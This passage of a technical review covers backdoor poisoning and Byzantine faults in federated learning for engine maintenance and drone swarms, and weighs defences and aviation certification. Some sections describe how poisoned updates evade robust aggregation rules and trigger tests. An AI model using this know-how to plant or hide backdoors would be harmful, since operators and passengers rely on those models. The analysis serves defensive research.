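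The researchers explain these failures by how far a poisoned update lies from the honest ones. An attacker can pass Krum or a similar rule by staying close to the honest updates, but this weakens the backdoor, and some further training on clean data may erase it. Further training alone fails because, without such a rule, an attacker can send a large update that embeds the backdoor too deeply to remove without damaging the model.

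They therefore combined the two. After the robust rule had produced the shared model, the server trained it further on a small trusted dataset. With eight of twenty clients malicious, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100 to 27 per cent under Krum, and from 98 to 14 per cent under FLAME. Two malicious clients could still defeat a median-based rule with the same step added.

The researchers count an attack as defeated if it succeeds on less than half of the inputs. That standard is lenient for engines, because a 27 per cent success rate would mean missing more than a quarter of the failing engines that carry the pattern. Krum with further training classified 76 per cent of normal images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the undefended model under the same attack.

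The server also needed 2,000 trusted images, 4 per cent of the training data. The same share of the 200 engines in Mitra and colleagues' main federation would be eight engines that ran to failure, which would be a lot for airlines to provide.

### Testing with known patterns

Mitra and colleagues recommend that operators keep a set of records with added patterns and test the shared model on them in every round. This test would have exposed the backdoor in their study. However, passing it only shows that the model resists the patterns in the set.

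The number of possible patterns grows too quickly to test them all. Each record in the engine study has 17 sensor readings for each of 30 cycles, or 510 readings in total. Changing them one at a time is easy, but there are 129,795 pairs and about 22 million groups of three, and each reading in a group can take many values.

A defence's success against one kind of backdoor also does not predict its success against another. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same defences against several kinds of backdoor on images, with one client in ten malicious. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for CIFAR-10 and for FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer. The A3FL and IBA attacks tailor the pattern to the model.

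| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, FedAvg | CIFAR-10, Krum | FEMNIST, FedAvg | FEMNIST, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2 | 5.1 | 65.2 | 0.2 |
| Rare but natural inputs | 46.6 | 32.5 | 91.6 | 96.5 |
| Tailored pattern (A3FL) | 96.9 | 31.9 | 60.1 | 3.4 |
| Tailored pattern (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

A test with the fixed pattern would have made Krum look excellent on both datasets. The backdoor on rare inputs is a particular concern for engines because it needs no artificial pattern. An attacker could choose an unusual but real combination of readings, and few honest airlines would have records that contradict the false answer.

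Other robust rules sometimes made the backdoor more effective. With the fixed pattern, the geometric median raised the success rate from 58 to 81 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 65 to 99 per cent on FEMNIST. Backdoors can also persist after the attack stops. In the CIFAR-10 test, the server trained for another 300 rounds after the attack, and under FedAvg the fixed pattern still worked on more than half of the inputs for 263 of those rounds.

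A failed test does not necessarily mean that the model was poisoned, because the pattern may also fool an unpoisoned model. Dao and colleagues found that a tailored pattern worked on up to 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images before any client had poisoned the model. In such cases, part of the weakness lies in the model, and no aggregation rule can remove it by excluding attackers.

Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on sensor data in *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*. They divided recordings from one receiver among ten simulated drones, two of them malicious, and trained a shared detector for GPS spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals to make a receiver report the wrong position. The backdoor made the detector accept counterfeit signals in which one measurement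 had a value typical of authentic signals.

A detector trained without the attack already accepted 64 per cent of these altered signals, because the change removed some of the evidence of spoofing. A detector trained using FedAvg under the attack accepted 88 per cent. The backdoor therefore added 24 percentage points, so the raw success rate of 88 per cent would exaggerate its effect.

This backdoor was also detectable in the ordinary tests. Overall accuracy fell only from 71 to 69 per cent, but the share of unaltered counterfeit signals that the detector caught fell from 53 to 36 per cent. Reporting missed attacks separately would have warned the operator.

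The paper's defence relies on trusted recordings at the server. The server takes counterfeit samples, replaces one measurement at a time with a typical authentic value, and runs every submitted model on them. A model that accepts far more of these samples than the others gets little weight, and the server then takes the median of the weighted updates. Because the server tries eight measurements in turn, it doesn't need to know which one the attacker chose.

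With similar data on every drone, the new defence removed the backdoor's effect. Multi-Krum did almost as well with two attackers, the number it was set for. With four, the backdoor added 28 points under Multi-Krum, while the result under the new defence stayed within three points of the honest detector's.

Comparing models stopped working when the drones held different proportions of counterfeit signals, because honest models then responded differently from one another. The share of attackers' updates that the server flagged fell from 100 per cent to 8 per cent and then to zero. The median provided most of the remaining protection.

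The test also somewhat favoured the defence, because the server inserted the same value that the attackers had used. Jedrzejczak and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, in which the attackers trained their models to pass the server's test, but this training destroyed the backdoor. That result depends on the close match between the test and the attackers' pattern. An attacker whose pattern the test did not cover would not face the same conflict between passing the test and keeping the backdoor.

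### Looking for the false answers instead of the pattern

An attacker can vary the pattern, but its training data must keep teaching the same false lesson. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, use this to protect models that forecast sensor readings. Let $x$ be a history that contains the pattern, $Y_0$ its natural continuation, and $\Delta$ the change that the attacker made to that continuation in the training data. If training minimises the squared error, the ideal forecast $f$ satisfies

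$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid x]$$

The backdoor shifts the forecast by exactly the average of the false changes, so it works only if that average isn't zero. The changes must therefore have something in common, and each poisoned example gives the defender more evidence of it.

SafeTime looks for unusual movements in the data that recur more strongly than readings at the same time on other days. It then replaces the suspicious values with estimates from other sensors before training starts. On traffic, weather and electricity data, it reduced the effect of four published attacks from as much as 99.8 percentage points to at most 9.6. In tests with attackers who knew the method and could try out their false data on it, SafeTime reduced the effect from between 73 and 95 points to no more than 1.5.

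SafeTime needs the training data, which a federated server doesn't have, and a malicious airline would not run the check on itself. It could still help an honest airline whose records someone else has altered, such as a contractor with access to the maintenance database. It would need adapting first, because engine readings drift with wear instead of following a daily cycle. A simpler check based on the same idea would compare the labels with workshop records, since a backdoor like the one in the engine study needs failing engines to be labelled healthy.

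### TASER: filtering updates in a drone swarm

Drones that exchange updates directly with their neighbours have no server to run such tests. Huang and Yang (2026), in *TASER*, propose a defence for these swarms that doesn't try to identify the attackers. Each drone uses only those parts of its neighbours' updates that matter for its own task:

1. The drone computes gradients on several batches of its own data. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each gradient as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A coefficient gives the size of each wave.
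2. It scores each frequency by how large its coefficients are and how well they agree between batches.
3. It keeps the frequencies with the highest scores, for example the top 10 per cent, and asks its neighbours for those coefficients only.
4. It combines the coefficients and transforms the result back into an ordinary update.

If $c_{b,k}$ is the coefficient of frequency $k$ in batch $b$, the score is

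$$s_k = \alpha\sum_b c_{b,k}^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\Bigl|\sum_b c_{b,k}\Bigr|$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between size and agreement. With $\alpha = 0.5$, coefficients of 0.3 and 0.3 in two batches give a score of 0.39, while 0.3 and −0.3 give only 0.09. The method also saves bandwidth, because the drones send a fraction of each update.

Huang and Yang developed TASER after comparing the updates of honest and malicious clients. Attackers who closely imitated honest updates tended to concentrate their changes in a narrow band of middle frequencies. Discarding most frequencies removes much of that band.

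TASER was tested in a simulation with 200 clients, 40 of them malicious, and ten clients were chosen at random in each of 100 rounds. The models classified handwritten characters and CIFAR-10 photographs. TASER kept the attack success rate below 20 per cent against two stealthy attacks. Accuracy fell by about 5 per cent on the photographs and hardly at all on the characters. Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median were largely ineffective, and in some tests the backdoor worked better with them than with no defence.

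The share of frequencies that each drone keeps has to be chosen carefully. Keeping 10 per cent reduced the attack success rate on the photographs to about 15 per cent. Keeping 30 per cent left part of the backdoor in place, and keeping 5 per cent made the model much less accurate.

The test involved no drones, radio links or sensor data, despite the method's intended use. It also picked ten clients at random, whereas a drone in a swarm may be able to reach only its neighbours. The paper announces a convergence analysis but does not contain one. The frequencies also depend on the order in which the software lists the parameters. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the coefficients but not its predictions, so the pattern that Huang and Yang found may not carry over to other networks.

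The tests of TASER also did not include an attacker that knows about the defence and tries to hide the backdoor in the frequencies that honest drones keep. All seven existing defences tested in *Hammer and Anvil* failed once the attackers adapted to them, so TASER's 20 per cent figure is best treated as provisional.

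## Working without a trusted server: aircraft computers and drone swarms

A trusted server combines a single list of updates and sends the same model to every client. Drones that exchange updates directly have no common list, because a Byzantine drone can send different updates to different neighbours.

Suppose drones A and B are honest and drone C is Byzantine. For one parameter, A has the value 0 and B has 1. In each round, A and B each replace their value with the median of that value and the two they receive. C sends 0 to A and 1 to B. A then has 0, 1 and 0, so it stays at 0, while B has 1, 0 and 1, so it stays at 1. C can keep A and B from ever getting closer by repeating this every round. A server running the same median would receive one value from C and send both drones the same result.

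### Why three nodes are not enough

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that, without signatures, a group of computers can be sure of agreeing despite $f$ faulty members only if it has at least $3f+1$ members. Tolerating one fault takes four computers, and tolerating two takes seven.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), explained the result with an army. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of these officers may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

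1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

With only two lieutenants and one traitor, no method can guarantee both conditions. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack to satisfy the second condition. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, and therefore attacks again. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

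Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such algorithms are often wrong, and they refer to the 1980 paper for the rigorous proof. The limit for larger groups follows from the fact that three computers cannot cope with one faulty one. If six computers could cope with two faulty ones, three computers could each simulate two of the six. One faulty computer would then control only two simulated ones, so the three could cope with one fault, which contradicts the result for three.

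Even if drones only need nearly equal parameters, approximate agreement is no easier to reach. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

Signatures remove the limit because a traitor can no longer misreport an order. If lieutenant 2 claims that the commander ordered a retreat, lieutenant 1 can ask for the signed order. If the commander signed two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other, conclude that the commander is a traitor, and both fall back on a default such as retreating. With unforgeable signatures, the loyal lieutenants can agree on the order however many traitors there are. But if the nodes then take a majority vote over the agreed values, most of those values must come from honest nodes, so the vote requires $2f+1$ nodes.

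### Agreement among four nodes

For four nodes and one fault, Lamport and colleagues' algorithm without signatures takes two exchanges of messages:

1. The sender sends its value to the other three nodes.
2. Each of the three forwards the value it received to the other two.
3. Each of the three now has three values, one directly from the sender and two forwarded. It takes the majority value, or the median if the values are numbers.

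A node that receives nothing uses a default value in place of the missing one.

Suppose the sender is honest and sends 5, but node 3 is faulty and forwards 9 to node 1 and 0 to node 2. Node 1 then has 5, 5 and 9, and node 2 has 5, 5 and 0, so both take the median, 5. If instead the sender is faulty and sends 1, 5 and 9 to three honest nodes, they forward these values to each other and all hold 1, 5 and 9. All three nodes therefore agree on the median, 5, even though the value is meaningless in this case.

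The algorithm assumes that every message arrives intact, that the receiver can identify the sender, and that a node can detect a missing message. Wired links between computers in one aircraft come much closer to meeting these assumptions than radio links, where jamming and stolen identities break all three.

Agreement also uses bandwidth. Each update takes nine messages among four drones, so sharing all four updates takes 36 messages per round. With seven drones and two faults, the general version takes 156 messages per update, or 1,092 for all seven. At 120 kilobytes per update, the size of the engine model discussed earlier, that is about 131 megabytes per round, compared with 1.7 megabytes if a server collects seven updates and sends back seven copies of the model. Later algorithms need far less traffic, and drones could agree on short fingerprints of the updates instead of the full updates.

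### Byzantine faults in aircraft hardware

The Byzantine fault problem came from aviation. In a note on the 1980 paper, Lamport credits the problem's formulation to the people at the research institute SRI who were working on SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), a computer for aircraft control. SIFT combined several general-purpose computers that exchanged messages in pairs to reach agreement, according to the encyclopedia article *Byzantine fault*. Until then, engineers had generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

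Faulty hardware can send conflicting messages even without an attacker. NASA's *Test Stories* describes an experiment in which researchers exposed the TTP-C1, a communication controller, to heavy ions. The radiation flipped bits in its registers and memory, and over many thousands of runs Byzantine faults caused several failures of the whole system. In most of these failures, the controller transmitted at the edge of the permitted interval, where a message can be in time for one receiver and too late for another, leaving two healthy computers with different information. The chip was a first-generation design, and improved versions followed.

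There have also been incidents in service. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) discusses such faults from a practitioner's point of view. According to a synopsis by the German research group RVS, it recounts a series of incidents in the digital control system of a major fly-by-wire airliner that almost led to the grounding of the type.

Lamport learned in 1997 from a former Boeing employee that the company's airliner engineers had known about Byzantine faults since 1986. Engineers working on Boeing's military aircraft and on the space station did not understand the problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and neither did those at McDonnell Douglas. Lamport also regrets that designers avoid signatures because they associate them with cryptography that takes a lot of computation. Signatures that only have to withstand random hardware faults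 can be much simpler, and $2f+1$ processors are then enough. A drone swarm with a deliberate attacker does need cryptographic signatures.

### Identical outputs and differing updates

Redundant flight computers run the same calculation on the same inputs, so healthy ones should produce identical outputs. If two computers command an elevator angle of 2.3 degrees and a third commands 7.9, the third is faulty, and a vote removes its output. If a faulty sensor unit sent an airspeed of 250 knots to one computer and 260 to another, and the computers did not agree on a single value before voting, two healthy computers could command different angles and the vote might reject one of them.

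Honest clients in federated learning have different data, so their updates almost never match, and a vote on exact values would produce no majority even without an attacker. Lamport and colleagues considered generals with differing opinions who vote on whether to attack. A few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then "neither decision could be called bad". That reasoning doesn't apply to an engine model, where a large majority can outvote the one airline that has seen a rare fault.

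Drones can combine the two techniques by first agreeing on the list of updates and then all applying the same robust aggregation rule to it. Each drone then obtains the model that a trusted server would have produced. Without signatures, this takes $3f+1$ drones to tolerate $f$ Byzantine members, although an aggregation rule that tolerates any Byzantine minority needs only $2f+1$. Five drones could therefore tolerate two Byzantine members with a trusted server, but only one without it.

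The agreement algorithm ensures that the drones agree on which updates each of them sent, but not that those updates are correct. If a drone with a faulty camera sends the same false update to everyone, the algorithm delivers it unchanged. Only the aggregation rule, or a test on trusted data, can limit the harm it does.

### Combining neighbours' models

Most serverless learning does without full agreement. Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe a typical round: each node trains on its own data, exchanges results with its neighbours, and combines what it receives. For drone $i$, with the set $P_i$ of neighbours in radio range, the last step is

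$$w_i^{\text{new}} = F\bigl(\{w_i\} \cup \{w_j : j \in P_i\}\bigr)$$

where $w_j$ is drone $j$'s model after training and $F$ is a rule such as the median. The drones have to combine complete models here. If two drones with different models both added the same average change, the difference between them would remain.

This arrangement has no central computer that could fail or be corrupted, and it spreads communication across the swarm. But Gabrielli and colleagues point out that each node must provide its own security, and that connecting every node to every other scales no better than using a server. Whether the method works depends on which nodes can receive messages from which others.

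Each drone needs an honest majority among the models it combines; a majority across the whole swarm is not enough. In a swarm of 100 drones with three Byzantine members, a drone with four neighbours combines only five models, including its own. If all three attackers are among those neighbours, they supply the majority. Attackers can also fly close to a chosen drone to become its neighbours.

Agreement also depends on the links between different parts of the swarm. In a swarm of eight honest drones split into two squads of four, each drone might hear its own squad and one drone from the other. If the first squad's value for a parameter is 0 and the second's is 1, a drone in the first squad has 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean after dropping the highest and lowest values. In the second squad, both results are 1, so the squads never agree, even though nobody is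 attacking. Plain averaging would have brought their values together, but the robust rules discard the only message from the other squad as an outlier.

If a drone receives values from two members of the other squad, it has 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the trimmed mean rises to 0.25. More generally, suppose each drone drops at most $f$ values at each end and always keeps its own. Repeated combining brings the honest drones' values together if, for any two separate groups in the swarm, at least one group contains a drone with at least $2f+1$ neighbours outside its group. Up to $f$ of those neighbours may be Byzantine, which leaves at least $f+1$ honest outside values, one more than the drone can discard at either end. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

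For example, four fully connected drones are enough to defeat the attack from the start of this section. Suppose the honest drones hold 0, 0 and 1, and each drops the highest and lowest of its four values and averages the other two. Their results all lie between 0 and 0.5, whatever the Byzantine drone sends each of them. The largest possible gap between honest drones therefore halves in every round.

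Local training pulls the drones' models apart, while combining them brings them closer. For example, if each round of training widens the gap between two groups' models by 0.02 because their data differ, and combining then closes half the gap, the gap after combining settles at 0.02. If sparse links let the drones close only a tenth of the gap each round, it settles at 0.18. The drones then fly with noticeably different models, and testing one drone shows little about the others. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend that designers state whether they want a single shared model or a different one for each node.

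TASER, the frequency filter against backdoors described earlier, is designed for learning without a trusted server. Four other proposals from 2025 and 2026 are meant to protect drones or decentralised learning from Byzantine members, but each still relies on a trusted server, ground station or validation dataset.

### Collision avoidance with regional servers

Shit and Subudhi (2025), in *Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance*, claim tolerance of fewer than $n/3$ Byzantine drones. Their system has three layers:

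- Each drone estimates the risk of collision with neighbours within 100 metres and reacts in under 10 milliseconds.
- Regional servers, each responsible for 20 to 50 drones, train the shared model with a trimmed mean.
- The whole swarm uses an agreement protocol for critical decisions that are less urgent, and keeps a tamper-resistant log.

The researchers assume the limit of one third and do not prove it for their learning method. They take it from practical Byzantine fault tolerance, an agreement protocol. The limit would make sense for the third layer, but a trimmed mean on a trusted server has a different limit, which depends on how many values the server drops.

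The description of that step is also inconsistent. In a region with 31 drones, the algorithm sets $f$ to 10 and waits for 21 gradients. The paper's formula then drops ten values at each end and keeps only the median, which would withstand ten false values. But the text also describes dropping 20 per cent at each end, which is four of the 21 values. If ten values are false and all lie at the same end, six of them stay in the average. An anomaly check beforehand might remove some, but the published algorithm doesn't stop one drone from submitting several of the 21 gradients.

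Drones add random noise to their gradients for privacy, and the system increases the noise when it detects a threat. The extra noise could also help attackers, because it makes honest gradients differ more from each other, so a false one is harder to detect.

Shit and Subudhi tested the system in AirSim, a flight simulator, with 10 to 500 drones in a cubic kilometre of city. Without an attack, the collision rate was below 2 per cent. When attackers poisoned gradients and reported false positions, it stayed below 6 per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for FedAvg, and 89.1 per cent of missions succeeded. This is a large improvement in simulation, but 6 per cent would be far too high for real aircraft. The trimmed mean also does not protect against false positions, which the first layer uses directly. The researchers leave tests with real hardware to future work.

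### Competing operators and a satellite

*Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (Yang, Lyu and Jamalipour, 2026) describes a system with two Byzantine participants out of five. That is more than a third, but the generals' limit doesn't apply because a satellite acts as a trusted server. With a server, tolerating two Byzantine participants requires at least five in total.

The participants are companies that use drones to provide computing and communications in places such as disaster areas. They compete for customers in auctions, and each trains a bidding policy by reinforcement learning, which means learning from the rewards that its past bids earned. The satellite filters the gradients they send:

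1. It looks for gradients that have more than half of all the gradients, counting themselves, within a certain distance.
2. Among these, it picks the one closest to their average.
3. It accepts every gradient within the same distance of that one and averages them.
4. If it has accepted fewer than the expected number of honest gradients, it repeats the procedure with a larger distance.

The satellite needs to know the Byzantine share in advance to carry out the last step. It also recalculates both distances in every round from the gaps between all the gradients, including false ones, so attackers can influence these distances. Suppose three honest gradients lie 1 apart, and two false ones lie 2 away from each other and from the honest ones. The average gap is 1.7. If the method adds a margin for variation, the larger distance is at least twice the average, or 3.4, so a second pass would accept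 all five gradients.

In the simulation, two of the five companies sent gradients with heavy noise. The filter consistently found the three honest ones, and training converged. Training diverged without a filter, and a filter with a fixed distance sometimes accepted every company. Results were similar with two Byzantine companies out of six or seven. Noise is a fair model of transmission errors, but these companies are rivals, and one could send a small, carefully chosen false gradient instead.

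Tolerance of two in five is therefore a simulated result. Yang and colleagues' theorems concern the auction. One shows that a company cannot gain by promising more resources than it provides, but does not rule out a gain from sending false gradients.

### Drones that copy their neighbours

A robust rule depends on honest drones staying honest, but in some swarms they copy one another. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies drones that report a yes-or-no observation, such as whether a target is present, to a trusted ground station. The drones do not train a model. Normal drones imitate neighbours that appear successful, so attackers can lead them to report the opposite of what they observe.

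Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a drone's sensor is wrong, $\beta$ the number of malicious drones per normal one, and $P_a$ the probability that a malicious drone reverses its report. In the simplest version of their model, the share of normal drones that reverse their reports settles at

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r\beta\,(2P_a - 1)}{2\,(1+\beta-r)}$$

where $r = (1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is higher for more reliable sensors.

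With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and one malicious drone for every two normal ones, $p$ is 43 per cent if $P_a = 0.3$ and 61 per cent if $P_a = 0.8$. Ren and colleagues prove that normal drones end up mostly misled if and only if $P_a$ is above one half, regardless of the number of attackers.

That threshold is proved for this model, but the model behaves strangely. With no attackers, the formula gives $p = 1/2$, because sensing errors spread by imitation until the reports are worthless. Attackers who reverse 30 per cent of their reports therefore make the normal drones' reports more accurate than they would be without attackers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that imitation alone ruins the reports, and say that their results do not apply to swarms in which drones average their neighbours' values.

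Their defence predicts how often normal drones will be wrong and interprets the reports accordingly. If the station knows that 60 per cent of reports are false, it can treat a majority of "yes" reports as evidence for "no". In simulations with 500 drones and $P_a = 0.8$, majority voting was right less than 0.3 per cent of the time, while the new method was right at least 99.95 per cent of the time. Two reputation methods also failed, because they rewarded drones for agreeing with a wrong result. At $P_a = 0.3$, all these methods were right more than 99 per cent of the time.

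The station needs estimates of $\beta$ and $P_a$. Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent when both estimates were wrong by up to 20 per cent. But if the true $P_a$ is 0.8, an estimate 20 per cent too low is 0.64, which is still above one half. An estimate on the wrong side of one half would be much more dangerous, because the station could reverse reports that were mostly correct.

The study suggests that counting attackers may underestimate the threat to model training. A drone that adopts a neighbour's false model passes it on, so its own neighbours may receive more false models than there are Byzantine drones.

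### Recording models on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep together. Each block of data contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the block before it. If someone changes an old block, its hash no longer matches the one in the next block, so the other computers can detect the change. The computers also need a way to agree on each new block. In Bitcoin, they compete to solve a puzzle that has no other use.

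*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) replaces the puzzle with model training. The method divides the clients into pools. In each round, every pool trains its own version of the shared model and combines its clients' updates with a rule such as Krum. The network then tests all the versions on a public validation set and adds the best one to the chain, and every pool fetches it for the next round. A false update can spoil only its own pool's version, which will probably lose the comparison.

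They tested this on four image datasets with 75 clients per round. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 when malicious clients trained on false labels and enlarged their updates. The network chose the version with the lowest validation loss.

| Method | No attack | One pool attacked | All pools attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no pools | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Pools with plain averaging | 96% | 96% | 16% |
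| Krum, no pools | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Pools with Krum | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Pools with plain averaging defended very well as long as one pool had no attackers. Once every pool contained an attacker, the protection came from Krum. Krum worked equally well without a blockchain, but it lowered the score by at least 12 percentage points when nobody attacked. The researchers made sure that at least one pool always met the conditions of its aggregation rule, so the last column does not show the worst case.

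García-Márquez and colleagues describe the redundancy as a "probabilistic guarantee of Byzantine Fault Tolerance", but they do not prove it. They show the benefit only in simulation, without aviation data. Their evidence that it protects against backdoors is weaker. When every pool was attacked on CIFAR-10, pools using Krum scored 58 per cent on the attacker's task, compared with 88 per cent for pools using plain averaging. The researchers consider the defence successful because the loss on that task was high, and they suggest rejecting predictions with low confidence. However, the average loss can also be high when a model confidently gives the attacker's answer on some images and confidently gives a different answer on others. A confidence threshold would not reject the attacker's answers in that case.

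A small group of airlines would have trouble forming the pools. If six airlines split into three pools, each pool would have two members, too few for Krum, and the network would discard the work of four airlines in every round. The airlines would also need a public validation set of data from engines that ran to failure.

The chain can prove which model won and that nobody has altered the record since, which would help in a dispute between airlines about who submitted what. But the only evidence that the model works well comes from the validation set, and a server could run the same test without a blockchain. If the winning model contains a backdoor that the validation data don't trigger, the chain preserves that model unaltered and every pool starts the next round from it.

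## What evidence an aviation regulator would need

The amount of evidence a regulator would need depends on how people or aircraft use the shared model's output. If an engine model only suggests extra inspections, a poisoned version wastes inspectors' time or misses faults that ordinary inspections may still find. A poisoned model that steers a drone or moves an airliner's elevator could cause a crash before anyone notices the poisoning.

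The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by the part a human plays. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) describes Level 1 systems as supporting a person's analysis or decision, which fits a tool that advises a maintenance engineer. Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement.

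A separate scale measures how much harm a failure could do. Engineers give each function a design assurance level from A to E, and the highest levels require the strictest checks. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the five levels correspond to five hazard classes, from catastrophic to no safety effect.

In the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA said it would initially accept no machine-learning components at the two highest levels, which cover the most critical functions. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. An engine model trained on known failures could therefore be accepted at a higher level than a drone's anomaly detector trained on unlabelled flight data.

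### When a maintenance tool needs qualification

EASA's 2026 paper suggests that a tool needs qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose, if staff rely on any of its outputs without fully and independently verifying them. The tool may not need qualification if staff verify its outputs this way.

The risk from an engine model depends on how the airline uses it. Engineers can verify a warning by inspecting the engine, but without a warning they have no reason to inspect it. Normal scheduled inspections provide a second check, but if the airline uses the model to postpone them, nothing else may catch a missed warning. The backdoor that hid almost 95 per cent of failing engines in Mitra and colleagues' test would be far more dangerous if an airline used the same software to postpone inspections.

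### The rules in late 2026

Europe's AI rules for aviation are still proposals. EASA published the first in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, setting out general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments until 12 August.

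In the United States, the FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for models that don't change in service. These regulations require the designer to show that a system does its job and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. In 2024, the FAA lacked an agreed method of showing this for a neural network, whose parameters engineers cannot trace to written requirements. It planned to settle criteria project by project, with position papers in early 2026, but had set no date for general guidance. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical uses might be possible between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

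In Europe, the regulations known as Part-IS already require aviation organisations to manage information-security risks and to detect, respond to and recover from incidents (European Business Aviation Association, 2025). Their measures must be proportionate to the possible effect on aviation safety. The rules have applied to aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and to others, including airlines and maintenance companies, since 22 February 2026 (Papageorgiou, 2026, *Part-IS is now fully applicable*). *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, adds that management is accountable for compliance.

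A federation would have to fit its handling of suspicious updates into these duties. Since a strange update may come from an attack or a broken probe, the airline that sent it would have to check both its computers and its sensors. A software company that runs the server may not be on Papageorgiou's list. If it isn't, the airlines would need a contract that requires it to report what it finds.

### Who answers for data that nobody else can inspect

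The FAA holds a system's designer responsible for its performance, regardless of how the system was created. EASA wants applicants to explain how they selected, labelled and protected the data, and whether the data represent the conditions in service. In a federation, the applicant would have to answer for records that the other airlines will not let it see.

Landau and colleagues present their scheme, in which airlines test the shared model on private data, as support for certification. But an airline that has mislabelled its engines will test the model against those wrong labels, so someone still has to examine the records.

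An independent auditor, rather than a competitor, could visit each airline, compare the labels with workshop reports, and tell the federation only whether the data passed. The auditor could also repeat some of the airline's training to confirm that it used those data. The airline would have to keep the dataset, the starting model and the random seed for each round, and the auditor would allow for small rounding differences between computers.

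Suppose an airline falsifies ten of its fifty updates. An auditor who repeats the training for five randomly chosen rounds has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. With ten rounds, the chance is 92 per cent. Repeating the training catches an update that doesn't match the data, but it doesn't catch false sensor readings, because honest training on them produces the same update each time. The auditor therefore also needs the workshop reports.

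### Does every retraining need approval?

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A designer may retrain a learned model on data from service, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. The FAA wants this assurance to be proportionate to the risk, and recognises that repeating it limits how often a designer can update the model.

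A federation can therefore train for fifty rounds and seek approval only for the model it releases at the end. If it released the model after every round, it would need evidence for fifty versions. Drones that combine their neighbours' models during a mission would be using learning AI. The FAA expected assurance methods for learning AI to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, and said that such systems may need new regulations.

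Private output layers also add work, because six airlines would have six different models. A regulator could infer little about one airline's output layers from a good test result at another, so each airline would need its own evidence.

### Justifying a limit on compromised airlines

A robust aggregation rule tolerates up to $f$ Byzantine clients, but somebody has to justify the value of $f$. Suppose seven airlines form a federation with $f=2$, the smallest size at which Krum's original guarantee covers two attackers. If each airline has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that three or more are compromised is

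$$\sum_{k=3}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{7-k} \approx 0.000034$$

or about 1 in 29,000.

Suppose all seven use the same maintenance software, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an attacker compromises its supplier and reaches them all. The total risk rises to about 1 in 970. Using the median with $f=3$ would hardly help, because the shared supplier accounts for nearly all the risk. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate for a deliberate attack.

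A more defensible approach is to base $f$ on what the airlines share, such as owners, software, contractors and login systems. The value of $f$ should be at least the number of airlines that a single break-in could reach. If three airlines share a contractor, $f$ has to be at least three, and the federation needs seven members even for a rule that works with any honest majority. If every airline runs the same federated-learning software, one flaw could reach them all, and no value of $f$ is large enough.

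Compliance with Part-IS would be evidence that each airline is hard to compromise, but it would not make the airlines independent of one another, since seven well-run airlines can all trust the same supplier.

### Why five training runs do not give a failure probability

Most published engine results are average errors over a few training runs. A safety assessment needs the probability of a dangerous failure, which an average error doesn't determine.

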